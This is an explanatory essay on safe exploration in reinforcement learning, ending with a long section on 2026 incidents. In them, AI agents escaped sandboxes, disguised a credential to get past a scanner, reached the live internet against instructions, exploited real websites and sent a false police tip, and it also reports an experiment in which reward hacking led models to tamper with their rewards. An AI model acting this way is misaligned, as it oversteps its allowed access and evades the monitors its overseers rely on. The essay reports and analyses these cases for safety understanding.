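Asking works best when a task is hard because it is long. In the lock with the river, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of junctions, while the chance of surviving by guessing halves with each junction. If a task is hard because two options are almost equally good, the mentor may not know which is better either. But if both are safe, the learner can try them itself without asking, as Kosoy's agent does.

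The agent needs many more answers when situations differ in many ways. To cover slopes from 0 to 20 degrees at intervals of 1 degree, the robot needs about 20 answers for each action. If the width of the street matters too and is divided as finely, it needs about 400, and with six such features it needs 64 million. In the 2025 guarantee by Plaut and colleagues, the share of steps on which the agent asks is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps with n features, so it falls more slowly when there are more features.

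| Features | Share of a million steps spent asking | Longer run needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect starting with recorded data to reduce the number of questions considerably. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. For example, a robot that mistakes an icy slope for a dry one will drive down it without asking. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still unsolved.

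Advice given in advance saves the agent from having to ask questions, but it may not fit the situation. In the game *Kangaroo*, *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an agent learned well on its own but much worse when told to go up whenever it was on a ladder. In a block-stacking task, an agent earned higher and more stable rewards when it asked an expert about the situations that were causing trouble.

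### When the task is beyond the mentor

The methods require different things from the mentor:

| Method | What the mentor must do | What the learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | avoid the harm in question | at least the mentor's reward, eventually |
| Familiarity test (Plaut and colleagues) | follow a learnable policy, with similar answers for similar situations | nearly the mentor's safety and reward |
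| Delegation (Kosoy) | never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | nearly the best possible reward |
| Intervention (Saunders and colleagues) | recognise danger in time to stop it | no formal guarantee |

Cohen and colleagues prefer intervention if the mentor can reliably spot risky actions, since it disturbs the learner least. But they think that in complex environments, a mentor may never carry out some dangerous plan simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may then fail to recognise the danger when an agent starts on it. If so, asking the mentor what to do is safer than asking for approval of the agent's plan.

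A learner can get more reward than its mentor without knowing more about danger. Mentee did this on the grid by using what the mentor's random wandering had revealed about safe cells and rewards. But if no engineer has ever tried the suspension dial above 5, the mentor never demonstrates setting 9, which is the best action. Kosoy's condition then fails, because it requires the advisor to have some chance of taking the best action. The robot can either stay at setting 5 or guess about the higher settings and risk tipping over.

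Matching the mentor also helps little if the mentor isn't safe enough for the length of the task. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million steps without one. A learner that matched it perfectly would have zero regret but would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

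## Exploring in simulated or sealed environments

The delivery robot can use a simulator to try suspension setting 9, which no engineer has tested. It tips over at some of the settings on the way to 9, but it breaks nothing and learns that 9 is stable. A simulator also makes the lock with rivers easy, because a robot that drives into the water can start again at the depot. It learns the way through 20 junctions in at most 21 simulated trips and can then drive the real route without a mistake.

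All this assumes that the simulator represents the cobbles and the streets correctly. Suppose it has an independent 1 per cent chance at each junction of showing the wrong street as the correct one. On a route with 20 junctions, the robot then survives its first real trip with probability 0.99^20, or 82 per cent. With 40 junctions, the probability falls to 67 per cent. The people who build the simulator now have to find out where the danger is.

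### Simulators

A trial in a simulator does no physical harm, so the number of trials hardly matters for safety. Even the million or so trips that random driving needs in the 20-junction lock use only computing time.

A learner that picks whichever policy does best in a simulator tends to favour policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. Suppose a delivery robot can choose among 100 routes, each of which delivers 80 per cent of parcels on time. The simulator's estimate for each route has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the route that looks best will have an estimated rate of about 93 per cent. With 10,000 routes, that estimate rises to about 99 per cent, while the true rate is still 80. A wider search in a flawed simulator therefore increases the gap between the chosen policy's estimated and real performance.

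A common remedy, domain randomisation, trains the learner on many versions of the simulator, with different values for whatever the designers are unsure about. If they don't know where the suspension's resonance ends, they can vary the endpoint from 7 to 9.5 on the dial. Setting 9 then tips the robot over in a fifth of the simulated towns, and setting 10 in none. The learner will probably choose 10, which avoids relying on a guess about the cobbles but may be slower than 9 in the real town.

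Randomising doesn't help with something the designers left out of the simulator, such as how pedestrians react to a robot. In such cases the simulator may supply only a cautious starting policy, which the learner improves through real trials, as SOOPER's race car did.

### Learned world models

When nobody can write down how an environment works, a learner can use its own experience to train a network, called a world model, to predict the next state and reward. The learner then practises on sequences that the model generates, as DreamerV3 did in *Minecraft*. This reduces the number of real trials, but the model still needs some to learn from.

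A world model is least reliable where the learner has no data, which is also where unknown dangers are. If the robot has never turned its dial above 5, the model will still predict what happens at setting 7, perhaps by continuing the trend from lower settings. The robot could then learn, by practicing inside the model, to use a setting that would wreck it.

A real trial at setting 7 could destroy the robot, so the robot should assume something close to the worst, as SOOPER does when it estimates costs. If the trial were harmless, the robot could run it and collect the missing data.

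### Recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, without any new trials. A delivery robot, for example, could learn from logs of deliveries by human drivers and start work with a finished policy. The training harms nobody, but the policy may cause harm once the robot is working.

The logs contain little evidence about policies very different from the drivers'. Suppose the robot wants to judge a new route policy from 10,000 recorded trips, using only those on which the driver made the same choice as the policy at every junction. The number of usable trips depends on how often the driver and the policy agree at a single junction:

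| Agreement at each junction | Usable trips, 20 junctions | Usable trips, 40 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,179 | 6,690 |
| 90% | 1,216 | 148 |
| 70% | 8 | almost certainly none |
| 50% | almost certainly none | almost certainly none |

A learner that combines parts of different trips can use more of the data, as long as it can recognise the same junction in different logs. But it can't learn about streets that no driver drove on.

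Logs from careful drivers also contain few examples of danger. If the drivers never went near the canal in icy weather, the logs contain no accidents there, and a learner could wrongly infer that the canal is safe. The usual precaution is to keep the robot close to what the drivers did, but then it never tries setting 9, just as it wouldn't under a strict safety limit.

### Sealed copies of software

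Engineers can copy a program exactly, whereas a simulated town is only an approximation. An agent learning to migrate a database can practise in a sandbox, a sealed environment that holds a copy of the database. If the agent deletes the copy by mistake, it can start again with a fresh one. Skills learned there should carry over well because the program is the real one, although a sandbox leaves out live websites and their users.

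An agent that writes and runs code in a sandbox is using a real computer, and some of the commands it can try may let it out. A robot in a simulated town doesn't pose this risk, because it can only choose streets, and no street leads out of the simulator. The coding agent's exploration is safe only while the sandbox contains it, and exploring can itself test that containment.

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* describes training the agent across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. Casey Chu, one of the developers, said, "We essentially give the model all these tools, lock it in a room". The model then works out for itself when to use each tool. If one attempt in a million finds a way out of the sandbox, 500,000 independent attempts have a 39 per cent chance of finding one. But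 the attempts are not really independent, because identical sandboxes share the same flaws and a gap that one agent finds is open to all the others.

### Persistence and hard problems

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains that the persistence that made the model useful also gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

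In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only on an internal channel. It instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to post results on a public site. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and when a scanner blocked the attempt, it disguised a login credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome.

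Harder tasks can make a model more likely to cross a boundary because they can take more attempts. Suppose each attempt to get round an obstacle has a 1 per cent chance of crossing a boundary. A model that stops after three attempts, which may be all an easy problem needs, crosses one 3 per cent of the time, while a model that makes 300 attempts does so 95 per cent of the time.

If no permitted action can earn a task's reward, every rewarded attempt must have broken a rule or exploited a fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training environments that were open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contributed disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. During a month-long freeze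 on changes in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its production training environments for various faults.

OpenAI paused access to its long-running model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long rollouts, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

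### The incident of 20 September 2026

Two months later, an agent got past its restrictions during training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which draws on OpenAI's report. The agent had to use biographical clues to find information about the writer of a blog post, and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it tried other search engines, without success. It then guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy and looked there for the answer. After that failed too, it tested its network access, found a gap and reached an outside chatbot. It sent a test question and then 18 more, most containing clues from the task.

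The monitoring system raised an alert within about 15 minutes, according to the Israeli news site ynet, and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, though this would not shorten the time people take to decide.

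OpenAI said it would not resume training this model, although "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". So the reward was not encouraging the agent to leave the sandbox, at least in this task. But the penalty could not prevent the act, because reinforcement learning makes an action less likely only after the model has tried it and been scored. By then the questions had reached the outside service. Similarly, in the Lagrangian example, the penalty for collisions rose only after the robot had hit people.

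Rare actions are especially hard to remove this way. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving its sandbox in each rollout, most groups of rollouts contain no example to learn from. But over 100,000 rollouts, there is a 63 per cent chance that the model escapes at least once. Penalties for similar but harmless acts can help if the model generalises from them, although penalties alone did not end catastrophes in the Atari games that Saunders and colleagues tested.

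A penalty also depends on detection, and if a monitor catches only clumsy attempts, training can make the model better at hiding them. When Anthropic added a classifier to its riskier training environments, it modified the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitoring. For its evaluations, it built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This classifier works like a shield and, unlike a penalty, can prevent the first harmful act if it detects the danger.

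### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had already paused some training in the summer, after agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes that two-week pause and the three safeguards OpenAI relies on: monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach. The monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference (running the models) that it covered.

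Training resumed on 1 October. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet. The agents still use browsers and other tools, but in what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the restriction will stay until better safeguards justify wider access, but that OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would need to be.

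The stored web was already in use before the September incident, and the agent found a way out of that offline environment, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Some news reports instead present the stored web as a response to the incident. Afterwards, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which it says would have prevented the September access, and publicly committed to keeping the barriers in place.

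OpenAI also set teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses. They found ways to escape virtual machines, hidden channels between agents and, Business Standard reports, flaws in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. OpenAI says they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Because the agents had explicit instructions to break the defences and technical information to help them, the results show what a determined search can find but not how often an agent would try to break them during ordinary training.

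OpenAI can't disconnect everything, because researchers need outside connections to run and supervise their experiments. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler points out that physically separating the data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubts that the extra security would justify the cost.

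A stored copy of the web also limits what an agent can learn. The agent can practise searching and reading, but a saved page can't show how a live site would respond to something new. A missing page can make a task impossible, which is when agents tend to look for a way around the rules. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet.

Anthropic took a similar step on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, restricting internet access in internal evaluations rather than in training. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude models had exploited software flaws on real websites and submitted forms against instructions. In one case, a university's online analysis tool returned an error, and a model used a flaw in the site to run the calculation on the university's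 server. Another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It is also removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions.

Sealing an environment can create another problem if the model believes its actions there have no real consequences. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic suspects that some of the models explained away signs that the systems were real. It now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the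 instruction still applies if the model does have access. For the same reason, a simulator should score harm as if it were real, since otherwise the learner has no reason to avoid that harm later.

### Exploration, misalignment or a security failure?

Part of the September incident looks like ordinary exploration that went beyond its bounds. The agent tried the tool it had been given, then less and less appropriate alternatives, and reached the outside service only after the others had failed. This reading explains why such incidents happen on tasks where the usual methods don't work and why persistent models cause more of them. It also fits Anthropic's account of its own cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead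 of stopping.

Exploration alone doesn't explain why a model treats a restriction as an obstacle to get around. The model that disguised a credential wrote in its reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. Unlike a robot that tries an unknown street without information that it is forbidden, this model had information about the scanner's purpose. OpenAI classes circumventing restrictions as misalignment, meaning that the model pursues its task in ways its developers did not intend.

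Anthropic has experimental evidence that training can produce this tendency. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments with rewards that a model could cheat. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. The model may have found the first exploits by exploring, but being rewarded for them turned them into a habit that spread to other tasks. The experiment used a much higher concentration of faulty environments than normal training would, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating during training is the only cause of such incidents. Such cheating could still help explain a case like OpenAI's, where the reward penalised the behaviour, if the model had learned the habit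 from other tasks.

A security failure explains why the attempt succeeded. Without the gap in the network controls, the agent's last idea would have failed like the earlier ones. Closing the gap prevents that harm whatever the agent's reasons were, but the agent may still look for another gap. Anthropic therefore attributes its July incidents to both poor operational security and misalignment.

If the behaviour is exploration, caused mainly by failed searches, it should become rare once every task has a permitted solution. If it is misalignment, and the model has learned to put success above restrictions, the model should also break them on solvable tasks whenever that is quicker. The published accounts don't include a test that directly compares these explanations. OpenAI's July account also points to a simpler cause for some failures, since its models became worse at remembering their instructions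 as rollouts grew longer. A model that has forgotten a restriction may break it without searching for a way round it or deciding to ignore it.
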